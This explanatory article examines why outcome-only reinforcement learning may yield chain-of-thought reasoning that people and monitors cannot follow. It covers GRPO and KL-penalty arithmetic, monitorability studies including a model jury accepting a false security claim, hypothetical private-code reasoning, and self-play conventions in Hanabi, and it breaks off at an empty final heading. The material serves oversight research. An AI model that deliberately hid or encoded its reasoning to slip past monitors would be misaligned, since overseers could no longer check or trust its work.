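# Why reinforcement learning on outcomes can produce solutions that people and other models cannot follow, and what that means for oversight

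## Reinforcement learning on outcomes and what overseers read

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring what it tries and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. AI developers use the method to make large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, better at mathematics, programming and science. In these subjects the score is often an outcome-only reward, meaning that it depends only on the result. A checking program compares the model's final answer with the known one, or runs its code against a set of tests, and whatever the model wrote on the way there has no effect on the score.

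The text a capable model writes before its answer is also one of the main things people read to find out what the model is doing and whether to trust it. A model that is rewarded for reaching the right answer by any method may settle on methods that neither people nor other models can follow. Its overseers then have to trust the result or find another way to check it.

### From human text to rewarded answers

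In reinforcement learning, a language model is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability of each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far. The probability that the model produces a particular response is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. A reward is a number that scores a response. An update is a small change to the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, which makes some responses more probable and others less.

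Developers first pretrain the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, most of which people wrote. Before reinforcement learning begins, the model therefore already writes in human languages and argues in more or less human patterns. Reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answers is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an unusually pure case. The Chinese company DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to a pretrained model, skipping the usual stage in which a model first imitates worked examples. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning between the right pair of tags, so the reward was not quite outcome-only, but the second part concerned only layout. DeepSeek deliberately left the content between the tags unconstrained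 because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. It also avoided using a second neural network to grade the reasoning, because models in large training runs learn to exploit such graders. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run, which helps explain why developers like the method.

### One update by hand

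DeepSeek's training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each answer against other answers to the same question. The model samples a group of answers, 16 per question for R1-Zero, and the checker gives each a reward. The algorithm then works out an advantage for each answer:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if its advantage is negative. Suppose the model is asked "What is the sum of the odd numbers from 1 to 99?" and samples four answers (invented for illustration).

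| Sample | Reasoning | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | There are 50 odd numbers. Pair the first with the last: 1 + 99 = 100, then 3 + 97 = 100, and so on. That makes 25 pairs, and 25 × 100 = 2500. | 2500 | 1 | +1 |
| B | odds h50 sqf. yy 25,00 ok | 2500 | 1 | +1 |
| C | There are 50 odd numbers. Pair the first with the last: 1 + 99 = 100, then 3 + 97 = 100, and so on. That makes 24 pairs, and 24 × 100 = 2400. | 2400 | 0 | −1 |
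| D | odds h49 sqf. yy 24,01 ok | 2401 | 0 | −1 |

The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so their mean is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. A correct answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1, and a wrong one gets (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1. Every token in a response shares that response's advantage, as *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) explains, so the phrase "pair the first with the last" and the fragment "h50 sqf" get the same advantage. Sample C uses the right method and has a slip that a reader could find in seconds, but it gets the same −1 as the gibberish in D.

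If only one of the four answers were correct, its advantage would be about +1.73, because rare successes count for more. If all four are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) traces the main difference between three popular variants of the algorithm to how they treat the standard deviation, which is also calculated from the rewards alone. Length can also affect the update. In the version that *ReCo* (2026) sets out, the algorithm averages over the tokens of each response, so each token of a short correct answer has more weight in the update than each token of a long one. That would slightly favour B because it is short, but clarity is still not part of the calculation.

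Reinforcing A and B equally does not make them equally common, however. The algorithm can only reinforce what the model samples, and a model that has just been trained on human text will write something like A far more often than something like B. The starting model therefore matters a good deal, and developers often add a term to the objective that keeps the model close to it.

That term is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the model in training with a fixed earlier copy, the reference model. Write q for the probability that the reference gives a response, divided by the probability that the current model gives it. DeepSeek's penalty on that response is then

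q − ln q − 1

The penalty is zero when the two models give the response the same probability and positive otherwise. If training has made a response twice as probable as it was under the reference model, q is 0.5 and the penalty is about 0.19. The algorithm multiplies the penalty by a coefficient and subtracts the result from the objective.

In principle, this penalty is the part of the objective that protects readable reasoning, since the reference learned to write from people. It does so only indirectly, because it measures how unfamiliar a response is to the reference, not how hard it is to follow. It was also weak in DeepSeek's run, with a coefficient of 0.001. Differentiating the formula shows that, for any response that has become more probable than under the reference, the pull back is 0.001 × (1 − q), which is never more than 0.001. On the same scale, the push on sample B is 1. DeepSeek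 also replaced the reference with the latest version of the model every 400 steps, in a run of 10,400 steps. After the first 400 steps, the reference was therefore itself a product of reinforcement learning, and small drifts could add up. Other developers choose other settings, and some leave the penalty out.

### What an overseer can read

An overseer, whether a person or another model, has three things to read: the trained model's chain of thought, its finished solution, and the actions it takes with tools.

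The chain of thought (CoT) is the text a model writes while working, before its final answer. The reasoning column in the table above contains very short examples, whereas DeepSeek allowed R1-Zero tens of thousands of tokens. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) calls CoT a unique opportunity for safety because overseers can search it for signs that a model intends to misbehave, but concedes that some misbehaviour will go undetected. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) adds that monitoring CoT can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Outsiders often see only a summary of the CoT. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) points out that a summary may omit the hedging and backtracking an overseer would want to see, and may make the reasoning look more coherent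 than it was.

The model's finished solution, such as a proof, program or report, can be tidy even when its chain of thought was messy. A clean proof may be all a mathematician needs, but it doesn't show what the model tried and abandoned or why it chose this approach.

Actions matter most for agents, models that work through many steps by running commands, editing files or searching the web. Developers now commonly use one language model to monitor another. According to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the monitor reads the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought, or both. The record can also be too long for any person to read in full, even if every line is in plain English. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *Transect*, describe one test of AI agents on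 a research task that generated almost 13 million tokens.

Researchers can also look at a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, but they need special tools to interpret them.

### Legibility, transferability, faithfulness and monitorability

People often use "transparent" for several properties that can come apart.

Legibility is how well a given reader can follow a piece of reasoning or a solution and spot its errors. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores legibility for the person who asked the question, from 0 for gibberish to 4 for text that is easy to follow throughout. Flawless reasoning in Chinese therefore scores 0 if the question was in English. The same reasoning could get full marks on the paper's companion measure, coverage, which measures whether all the steps a reader would need are there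 in some form. The paper's legibility score measures only how easily the reader can follow the reasoning, not whether they can spot its errors, so confused reasoning can still score 4 if a person can see how it is confused.

People can check a result without understanding how it was found. If a model outputs the two prime factors of a 200-digit number, anyone with a computer can multiply them to confirm the answer, but this doesn't show how the model found them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) relies on tasks whose results can be checked in roughly this way.

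Tests of transferability use a second model instead of a human reader. *Beyond Correctness* (Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues, 2026) defines transferability as the extent to which another model can complete a partial piece of reasoning and reach a verifiably correct answer. The researchers cut a chain of thought off somewhere between 30% and 90% of its length, give the first part to a separate model, and check whether that model reaches the correct answer. Most models could finish sample A if it were cut after "and so on", but a model given sample B only up to "h50" would have to solve the problem from scratch.

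A transferability score is attractive because a program can compute it, but the second model can succeed for more than one reason. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) tested this on AIME problems. Models that had to answer immediately usually became correct only once the partial reasoning contained the final answer, while models that could keep reasoning often succeeded earlier. A strong second model may also solve the problem by itself. Interpreting the score therefore requires comparing it with the second model's unaided performance and checking for leaked answers.

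The choice of second model matters too. In *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), the small model Qwen3-0.6B benefited from partial reasoning by Qwen3-32B, a much larger model from the same family. It also benefited from the quite different reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, a model from another developer, but reasoning seemed to transfer better within a family. So Sample B might be clear to another copy of the model that wrote it.

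Faithfulness is how far the written reasoning reflects the process that produced the answer. Suppose the model had met the odd-numbers question many times in pretraining and already had the answer, 2500, before it began writing. Sample A would then be readable and correct, but would have played no part in the answer. Sample B could be the reverse, hard to read but used in reaching the answer, if "h50" were a note the model relied on, so that deleting it would change the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, make the same distinction between reasoning that an outsider can check but the model did not use, and reasoning that the model used but an outsider cannot check. In either case, the reader cannot validate how the model got its answer. Faithfulness is the hardest of these properties to establish. Emmons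 and colleagues hold that nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning.

UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Chain of thought is only one source of that evidence, so a model with no readable reasoning could still be monitorable if its actions showed what it was doing. Li and colleagues use a stricter test, in which a monitor must detect the behaviour more accurately than a simple baseline does, on cases it has not seen before. By that test, monitorability depends on the observer, as legibility does.

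Their experiments show that a monitor can fail even when it has the information it needs. They asked a model to find security flaws in code, then gave its analyses to a jury of three OpenAI models, along with the code and the reference answer. One analysis claimed that null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text in the C language, would make a length-counting function underestimate the space that two copying functions needed. This is false, because all three functions stop at the same null character. The jury accepted the claim unanimously, but a human expert rejected it. Over 59 such tasks, the jury's verdict of correct, partially correct or incorrect matched the human label 42% of the time, while always guessing "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. Two human experts with the same materials agreed with each other moderately well, so the materials contained enough information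 to judge the analyses.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues studied answers that changed after the model received a hint citing an authority. A monitor correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones, but a rule that looked only at the final answer did just as well, and seven attempts to find a compact mechanism inside the model failed. The monitor worked, but it remained unknown whether the reasoning was faithful. These are small studies of open models, so they are better evidence that the properties can occur separately than of how often they do.

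Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, organize most of these properties into five conditions. The chain of thought must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it must be in readable human language, it must be faithful, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning must improve on watching the actions alone. Failing any one of these conditions is enough to undermine the monitoring. Sample B fails the second. If the model had written sample A after settling on its answer, the sample would pass the second condition but fail the third, and someone reading only the text could not easily tell.

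## Theory: why rewarding correct answers does not favour reasoning others can follow

Samples A and B earned the same advantage in the odd-numbers example because the checker looked only at their answers. The general argument that outcome-only reward does not favour legible reasoning has four steps:

1. Many different texts can lead a model to the same right answer.
2. An outcome-only reward gives all of these texts the same score.
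3. The only reader whose understanding affects the score is the model itself.
4. Legible reasoning therefore lasts only if something other than the reward preserves it.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) proves, for a small puzzle, that many different reasoning texts can earn the same reward. The puzzle lists arrows, in any order, that join a set of points into two separate chains of equal length. Given a starting point, the model must name the last point of the chain that contains it. The model writes one point after another until it writes the last point of either chain, and earns a reward of 1 if that point is the right one. The model is a single-layer transformer, a small version of the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. With one setting of its parameters, it walks straight along the chain and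 scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. With another, it steps mostly backwards, sometimes forwards, and almost never across to the other chain. It can take thousands of steps to reach the right end this way, but it scores just as well.

A theorem in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states that all models that always answer a question correctly get the same expected reward on it. That reward is the total probability that the model gives to correct responses, so it is 1, the maximum, whether the model writes clear prose, shorthand or a mix of the two. The theorem covers only models that are always right. While a model still makes mistakes, it gets more reward for a way of writing that leads to fewer of them, whether or not anyone else can read it.

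Gunn, in the essay *Tuning chain of thought on questions with verifiable answers*, makes the point about readers. Gunn uses "self-reasoning" for reasons whose function is to persuade the model itself of the answer, whereas generally good reasoning would persuade "a diversity of agents". Rewarding correct answers is enough to produce good self-reasoning. But no other agent has any part in the reward, so Gunn expects the model to overfit its reasoning to what it understands. (Game-playing agents that practise only with copies of themselves can develop private conventions for much the same reason.)

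A model can extract a correct answer from text that few people could follow. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shuffled the sentences in finished chains of thought from four open models, then made the models answer immediately. Accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks changed by at most 4.5 percentage points, presumably because the models only had to find the sentence that stated the answer.

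Reasoning does not necessarily become illegible just because training gives no incentive to keep it legible. A model starts with a strong tendency to write like a person, so the outcome depends on whether training erodes that tendency. Gunn observes that most texts that lead to a right answer are unintelligible, and sees no reason why a model would keep to the intelligible ones. This argument is weak because a model does not choose evenly among all the texts that would work.

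### Drift and selection

Training could make reasoning less readable through drift or selection. Drift occurs when training neither favours nor discourages readable text, so random changes accumulate. Selection occurs when opaque text leads to correct answers more often, or is shorter where training rewards brevity, so training favours it even though nobody asked for it.

An idealised calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a model answers every question either in clear prose or in a private shorthand, and begins with odds of 1:99 on the shorthand. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, model training as a process in which the logarithm of the odds between two responses changes at a rate equal to the difference in their scores. Applied to the two styles, this gives

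change in ln(odds on shorthand) per unit step = success rate of shorthand − success rate of prose

The log-odds of the shorthand over prose start at ln(1/99), or about −4.6, and are zero when the two styles are equally common. If the shorthand is right 80% of the time and prose 70%, each unit step adds 0.1, so they reach zero after about 46 steps.

| Unit steps | Share of shorthand if it is right 80% of the time | If right 70% | If right 60% |
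|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 23 | 9% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 46 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 69 | 91% | 1% | 0.001% |
| 92 | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% |

A ten-point gap in either direction is enough for one style to replace the other almost entirely. The change is easy to miss early on, because someone reading ten transcripts after 23 steps would expect to find about one in shorthand.

The number of real model updates in a unit step depends on the learning rate. The number of steps the shorthand needs to catch up depends on the algorithm. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) show that under GRPO, the difference in average advantage between two kinds of reasoning is the gap in their success rates divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Here the standard deviation is about 0.45, so the shorthand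 would catch up in about 21 steps instead of 46.

Treating a style as a single unit that becomes more or less probable as a whole is a simplification, but some evidence supports it. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measured how much reinforcing one correct solution to a mathematics problem would raise the probability of other correct solutions. The effect was much stronger between solutions that used the same method than between solutions that used different methods, where it was small or slightly negative. The study compared solution methods, not writing styles, so it is still a guess that shorthand and prose would separate as cleanly.

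When two styles succeed equally often, the odds between them stay constant only on average. A real run samples a limited number of responses, so each batch will favour one style or the other by chance. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find that under GRPO the mix of correct responses drifts in this way until one response, or a few, takes over. The mathematics is the same as for genetic drift in a small population. Reassuringly, this means that with no selection the chance that a style eventually takes over equals its starting share, so shorthand that starts at 1% would take over in about one run in a hundred.

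Lochab and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the same algorithm. In their analysis, the more common of two correct responses gains on the rarer one in proportion to the difference in their probabilities. They confirmed this in a toy problem with three correct outputs. When all the outputs started out equally likely, whichever got ahead by chance came to dominate. The two papers disagree because they model an update differently. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a measure of distance between policies that cancels out how common each response is, whereas Lochab and colleagues assume that the update to a response grows with the number of times the model samples it. Neither description exactly fits a real language model, in which all responses share the same parameters.

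If Lochab and colleagues are closer to the truth, readable text also benefits from being common at the start. Ordinary gradient ascent also weights updates by frequency. On the two-style problem, it multiplies each step by 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of shorthand. When p is 1%, that factor is about 0.02. The better shorthand still wins, but it needs about 540 unit steps, instead of 46, to become as common as readable text.

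Both analyses leave out gradual change, which seems the most likely way for drift to do damage. A model can get from prose to "h50 sqf" by dropping an article, then shortening a term it uses often, then omitting a step it no longer needs to write, with each change small enough to be fairly probable given the last. Gunn's counting argument is stronger here, because if most small changes to a clear text make it slightly less clear and the reward penalises none of them, random changes will lower legibility on average.

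Selection could favour either shorter or longer reasoning. Shorthand fits more work into a limited number of tokens, and a model that runs out of tokens before answering gets no reward. But Wen and colleagues apply their formula to long and short chains of thought and conclude that training favours long ones, because smaller steps lead to a right answer more often. This could help explain why DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew longer during training. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect on an unrewarded trait. Although the reward depended only on the final answer, the reinforced responses were more "THINK-like" than the penalised ones in the same group of samples. Selection pressure can be even stronger when developers add a reward term that conflicts with honest reasoning.

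### What a readable start and the KL penalty protect

Starting with a model that writes readably protects readability directly, but only because the opaque style starts out rarer and takes longer to catch up. If shorthand began with a probability of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the same ten-point advantage would make it as common as the readable style in about 138 unit steps, three times as many. The protection is probably stronger than this idealised calculation suggests, because training cannot reinforce what the model never samples. With 16 samples per question, a style with a probability of 1% has about a 15% chance of appearing, and one with a probability of 0.01% has about a 0.16% chance. Lochab and colleagues argue that a response is unlikely to recover once its probability is below this sort of threshold. Over a long run, however, even rare styles appear occasionally.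 DeepSeek's 10,400 steps, with 16 answers to each question, produced at least 166,000 answers, and a habit rewarded on one question can carry over to others.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, argue that people should expect to understand a model's written steps if the model learned to write them by imitating people or pleasing human judges, and if any other incentives during training were weak. They consider an incentive directly opposed to human language worse than one that is unrelated to it, a distinction close to that between selection and drift. In March 2026 they judged that reinforcement learning on task success still shaped the chain of thought much less than pretraining did, so the chain of thought was probably still interpretable. They warn that scaling up reinforcement learning substantially could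 change this.

The KL penalty is meant to hold a model near its reference, and how well it works depends on whether the threat is drift or selection. In the two-style model with a fixed reference, the odds settle where

ln(odds on shorthand) = ln(odds in the reference) + (gap in success rates / penalty coefficient)

With no gap, the last term is zero and the penalty pulls the model back to 1:99. With a gap of 0.1 and DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001, the last term is 100 and the model ends up writing shorthand almost always. A coefficient of about 0.022 would hold shorthand at half of all responses, and keeping it to 2% would take about 0.14. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which widens the gap, so under GRPO both coefficients would have to be roughly twice as large.

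Huang and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For any fixed KL penalty, however large, the optimal policy gets arbitrarily close to using only the best strategy if the reward gap between that strategy and the next best is large enough. A strong penalty can still work when the gap is small, but developers who want large gains from reinforcement learning have a reason to keep the penalty weak. For the penalty to preserve readability, the reference model also has to stay readable, and DeepSeek did not keep its reference model fixed.

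### Why hard problems put reasoning into the text

A transformer produces each token in one forward pass through a fixed number of layers. Later layers can send results back to earlier ones only through a token that the model reads on its next pass. A calculation with more dependent steps than fit in one pass therefore has to go through the text. This necessity argument is a reason to expect a chain of thought on hard tasks whatever the reward is.

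Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind quantify the argument with a measure called opaque serial depth, the longest series of dependent operations that a model can carry out without passing through an interpretable step, such as a written token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate an upper bound of 11,662 elementary operations. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20 operations to this bound. If a model fed its internal state straight back into itself instead of writing tokens, the depth would grow in proportion to the number of thinking steps. This limit on opaque reasoning therefore depends on developers keeping the present design.

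He and colleagues prove a related result about accuracy. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy possible with a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the input. If a model's chain of thought is replaced with text that does not depend on the original, the model's accuracy cannot exceed this ceiling, however it was trained. To test this, they asked for the product of a sequence of elements from a mathematical group with 60 members. The order of the elements matters, and researchers believe that no fixed number of steps is enough for sequences of every length, even if each step does a great deal of work in parallel.

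Small transformers that had learned to write out the running product solved sequences of every length tested, up to 128 elements. When meaningless filler replaced the written steps, they scored between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the same as guessing (1.7%). Models trained with reinforcement learning on final answers still relied on the written steps. On sequences of 32 elements, they scored 71% to 80% with the steps and less than 2% without them.

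Larger models also depended on their chains for much of their accuracy on ordinary mathematics. Replacing the chain with filler lowered the accuracy of four open models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, by 52 to 60 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The largest model's accuracy fell by 82 points on the 2024 AIME. Without the chain, the four models still solved 13% to 33% of MATH-500, and the largest solved the most. For those problems, the necessity argument does not show that the written reasoning had anything to do with the answer.

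Even on hard problems, the argument establishes that reasoning must be present in the text, but only partly that it must be faithful. The model must do some of its reasoning in the text, but the words need not mean what they appear to mean. He and colleagues say that their theorems do not require a faithful or human-readable chain. Suppose a model renamed the 60 elements using a fixed private code and wrote every running product in that code. The text would still contain all the sequential work, and deleting it would still ruin the answer, but a person who took the names at face value would read the wrong product at nearly every step.

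In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count a token as an interpretable step only if it comes from a vocabulary whose meanings the model learned from text or other media that people can understand, and developers have not repurposed it to carry some other kind of data. The token still counts if reinforcement learning has made the text illegible in practice. They accept this so that a developer can calculate opaque serial depth before training begins, from the design and training plan alone. Among models with published weights, opaque serial depth has grown slowly in recent years. This is good evidence that hard reasoning still has to pass through tokens, but it doesn't show whether people can read them.

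### When the method that succeeds is also readable

Training on final answers alone can produce reasoning that is easy to follow, depending on the training examples. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that both direct and wandering solutions to their puzzle can earn nearly full reward, then examined which of them training would find. If enough examples start close to the end of a chain, the model learns to move straight along the chain, and the training time needed grows only with the square of the chain's length. The model then also solves longer cases than those in its training examples. If every example starts far from the end, the model's behaviour hardly changes, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the chain's length.

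Easy cases matter because their rewards are more informative. Early in training, the model sometimes jumps between the chains. On a long path it will almost certainly jump at least once, and after a jump it is equally likely to finish at either end. The reward is then close to a coin toss and reveals almost nothing about which steps were good. On a short path, a forward step often leads straight to the right answer, so forward steps succeed more often and training reinforces them, which favours step-by-step reasoning.

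The proof requires the model to start with a slight preference for forward steps, and it covers only a single-layer transformer with simplified training. For legibility, the puzzle's vocabulary is a more serious limit. The model can write only the names of points in the puzzle, so it cannot invent shorthand, and a person can follow any direct path it writes. The result therefore shows that outcome-only reward can produce orderly steps that really lead to the answer, but the restricted vocabulary already made those steps readable to others.

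Ran-Milo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small general-purpose language model that was free to write any text, on systems of arithmetic equations. Training only on problems of complexity 15 gave 52.9% accuracy on new problems of that difficulty, while training on a mixture of complexities from 1 to 15 gave 96.2%. In a version where the relevant equations formed a single chain, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back and then calculating forwards along it. Another model could therefore follow the text well enough to identify the method. This is encouraging, but the model already wrote in ordinary language before this training, and the obvious method for this task was also an efficient one. A preference for efficient methods would be less welcome on a task where people found the efficient method hard to follow.

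Wen and colleagues argue more broadly that training on answers favours correct reasoning. Their proof assumes that correct reasoning leads to a right answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, and then compares success rates as in the two-style calculation. When they trained a 32-billion-parameter model, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose steadily, as graded by a separate 8-billion-parameter model. On the easier training questions, though, nearly all the answers were right after 180 steps, while a substantial fraction still contained flawed reasoning. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail, for instance when a false belief from pretraining happens to give the right answer, and that training may then reinforce the flawed reasoning. Even when the assumption holds, the theorem shows only that training favours correct reasoning, which others may still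 be unable to follow.

### Predictions

The theory does not settle how legible a trained model will be, because the answer depends on success rates that only experiments can measure. It does predict different results for drift and for selection, and for the different kinds of protection:

- If selection favours opaque text, repeated runs from the same starting model should lose legibility in similar ways, and lose more of it with more training. If the cause is drift, the runs should differ from one another, and a modest KL penalty should keep most of them readable.
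- Bringing a model back to clear prose should cost accuracy if the opaque text was more successful, and cost little if the model merely drifted into it. The loss would be a legibility tax.
- If models overfit their reasoning to themselves, a trained model should get more out of its own partial reasoning than other models of similar ability do, and this difference should grow during training.
- If a model relies only on what its words mean to people, replacing its reasoning with a faithful paraphrase should leave its accuracy unchanged. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend this test, but note that an unfamiliar style can also lower accuracy for innocent reasons, so researchers should first give the model a little training on both the original and the paraphrased text.
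- Deleting the chain of thought should do most harm on problems with many dependent steps. Reasoning that played no part in the answer should be more common on easy problems.
- Pressure to be brief should speed up the move to shorthand. Giving a second reader a part in the reward should slow it down, provided that the second reader does not simply learn the shorthand too.

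## Game-playing agents whose strategies strangers cannot follow

Agents that play cooperative games are usually trained by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, so training doesn't reveal how far the agent has overfitted to itself. Researchers measure this by comparing its score with a copy of itself to its score with a separately trained partner, a pairing they call cross-play. If the score collapses in cross-play, the agent was relying on conventions that only its copies shared.

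### The lever game

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game of ten levers. Two players each choose a lever without communicating, and they earn a reward only if their choices match. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. In self-play, an agent settles on one of the nine at random, and its partner makes the same choice because it is a copy. Two separately trained agents therefore match about one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average, when they could have earned 0.9 every time by choosing the tenth lever.

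The nine levers earn the same reward, like samples A and B in the odd-numbers example, so drift determines which one an agent chooses. The choice is arbitrary, but this is hard to see when copies of the agent always agree on it.

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, randomly relabels the partner's version of the game during training. It uses only relabellings that leave the rules and payoffs unchanged. Two levers that pay 1 can swap labels, but neither can swap with the lever that pays 0.9. If an agent chooses the odd lever with probability p, its expected reward under other-play is

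0.9p² + (1 − p)² / 9

The formula divides by 9 because a relabelled partner that avoids the odd lever is equally likely to choose any of the other nine. Always avoiding the odd lever (p = 0) gives 0.11, while always choosing it (p = 1) gives 0.9. In the experiment, agents trained this way chose the odd lever and earned 0.9 both with strangers and with themselves. Ordinary self-play would never have found this solution, because an agent playing with a copy of itself can earn 1 instead of 0.9.

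### Private codes in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The team tries to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or spends a token to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The game ends if the team makes three wrong plays.

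Hints are scarce, so good players give them extra meaning. If partners agree to name a colour only when the card is safe to play, "green" also means "play this". Agents trained by self-play invent such codes too, but the codes differ between training runs. Hu and colleagues found an agent that hinted one colour to mean "discard your first card", while its partner from another run took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

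Researchers trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method, using four network designs and three runs of each. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with copies of themselves (self-play), but only 2.52 when playing with one another (cross-play). Adding other-play, which here shuffled the colours, raised the cross-play score to 15.32 and left the self-play score almost unchanged at 23.93. Training the agents to predict whether each card was playable also helped, and combining it with other-play raised the cross-play score to 22.07. Evidently, most of what made the original agents incompatible had not improved their self-play scores.

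The researchers then asked 20 members of a board game club to play one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. With the other-play agent, people averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With the self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games. Unlike some self-play agents, this one played well with agents that differed from it only in the random seed used for training, scoring 20.99. People can therefore struggle to follow an agent that similarly trained agents follow easily, which is a reason for caution when researchers use a second model as a stand-in for a human reader.

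Other-play can only remove codes that depend on the symmetries its designers specify. One agent trained with it used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours doesn't disrupt that code, because a hint means the same thing whatever its colour.

### Off-belief learning

A code works only if the partner reads it as intended. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) changes how agents learn to read one another and illustrates the idea with a small game. Alice and Bob share all rewards, but only Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can turn on a light without penalty, leave it off, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Unless she ends the game, Bob then either guesses the pet, for 10 points if he is right and −10 if he is wrong, or declines to guess, for 0.5 points.

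Self-play agents learn to use the light as a code and score 10. In some runs "on" comes to mean cat, and in others it means dog. As a result, when the researchers paired agents from different runs, the pairs scored 10 about half the time and −10 otherwise.

Off-belief learning trains each agent to interpret its partner's past moves as if they were made at random, while expecting the partner to play sensibly from then on. Bob then learns nothing from the light, because a random Alice would be equally likely to turn it on for either pet. A guess scores zero on average, so Bob would decline and take 0.5. Alice therefore expects 0.5 from using the light, 1 from ending the game, and 10 − 5 = 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes it. Every separately trained agent reaches the same conclusion, so strangers score 5 every time.

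In theory, the method produces the same policy on every run from a given starting assumption. Researchers can also repeat it. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as those of a level 1 agent instead of a random one, a level 3 agent interprets them as those of a level 2 agent, and so on. Conventions return, but in an order that every run shares. The results for two-player Hanabi include games with an agent that imitates human players:

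| Training method | Score with itself | Score with a separately trained agent | Score with the human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The self-play agents had different network designs from the rest, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Giving up conventions altogether made the level 1 agents easier to follow but lowered their scores by about three points. By level 4 this loss had almost disappeared. According to Hu and colleagues, giving an ordinary agent the literal meaning of each hint would not have worked, because it would still have developed its own conventions.

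Better imitations of human players have since confirmed the ranking. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built theirs from more than 100,000 two-player games on a website whose users follow a documented set of conventions. With these simulated partners, the off-belief learning agent, which was trained without any human games, scored 21.04, compared with 13.91 for other-play and 10.16 for plain self-play.

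Ordinary training settings also affect how private an agent's conventions become. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) studies a common bonus that rewards agents for keeping their choices varied. It proves that, in an idealised setting, a large enough bonus makes every training run reach the same strategy. In Hanabi, a much larger bonus than usual helped produce a record score in cross-play, where agents from separate training runs play together.

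### Rigid habits in Overcooked

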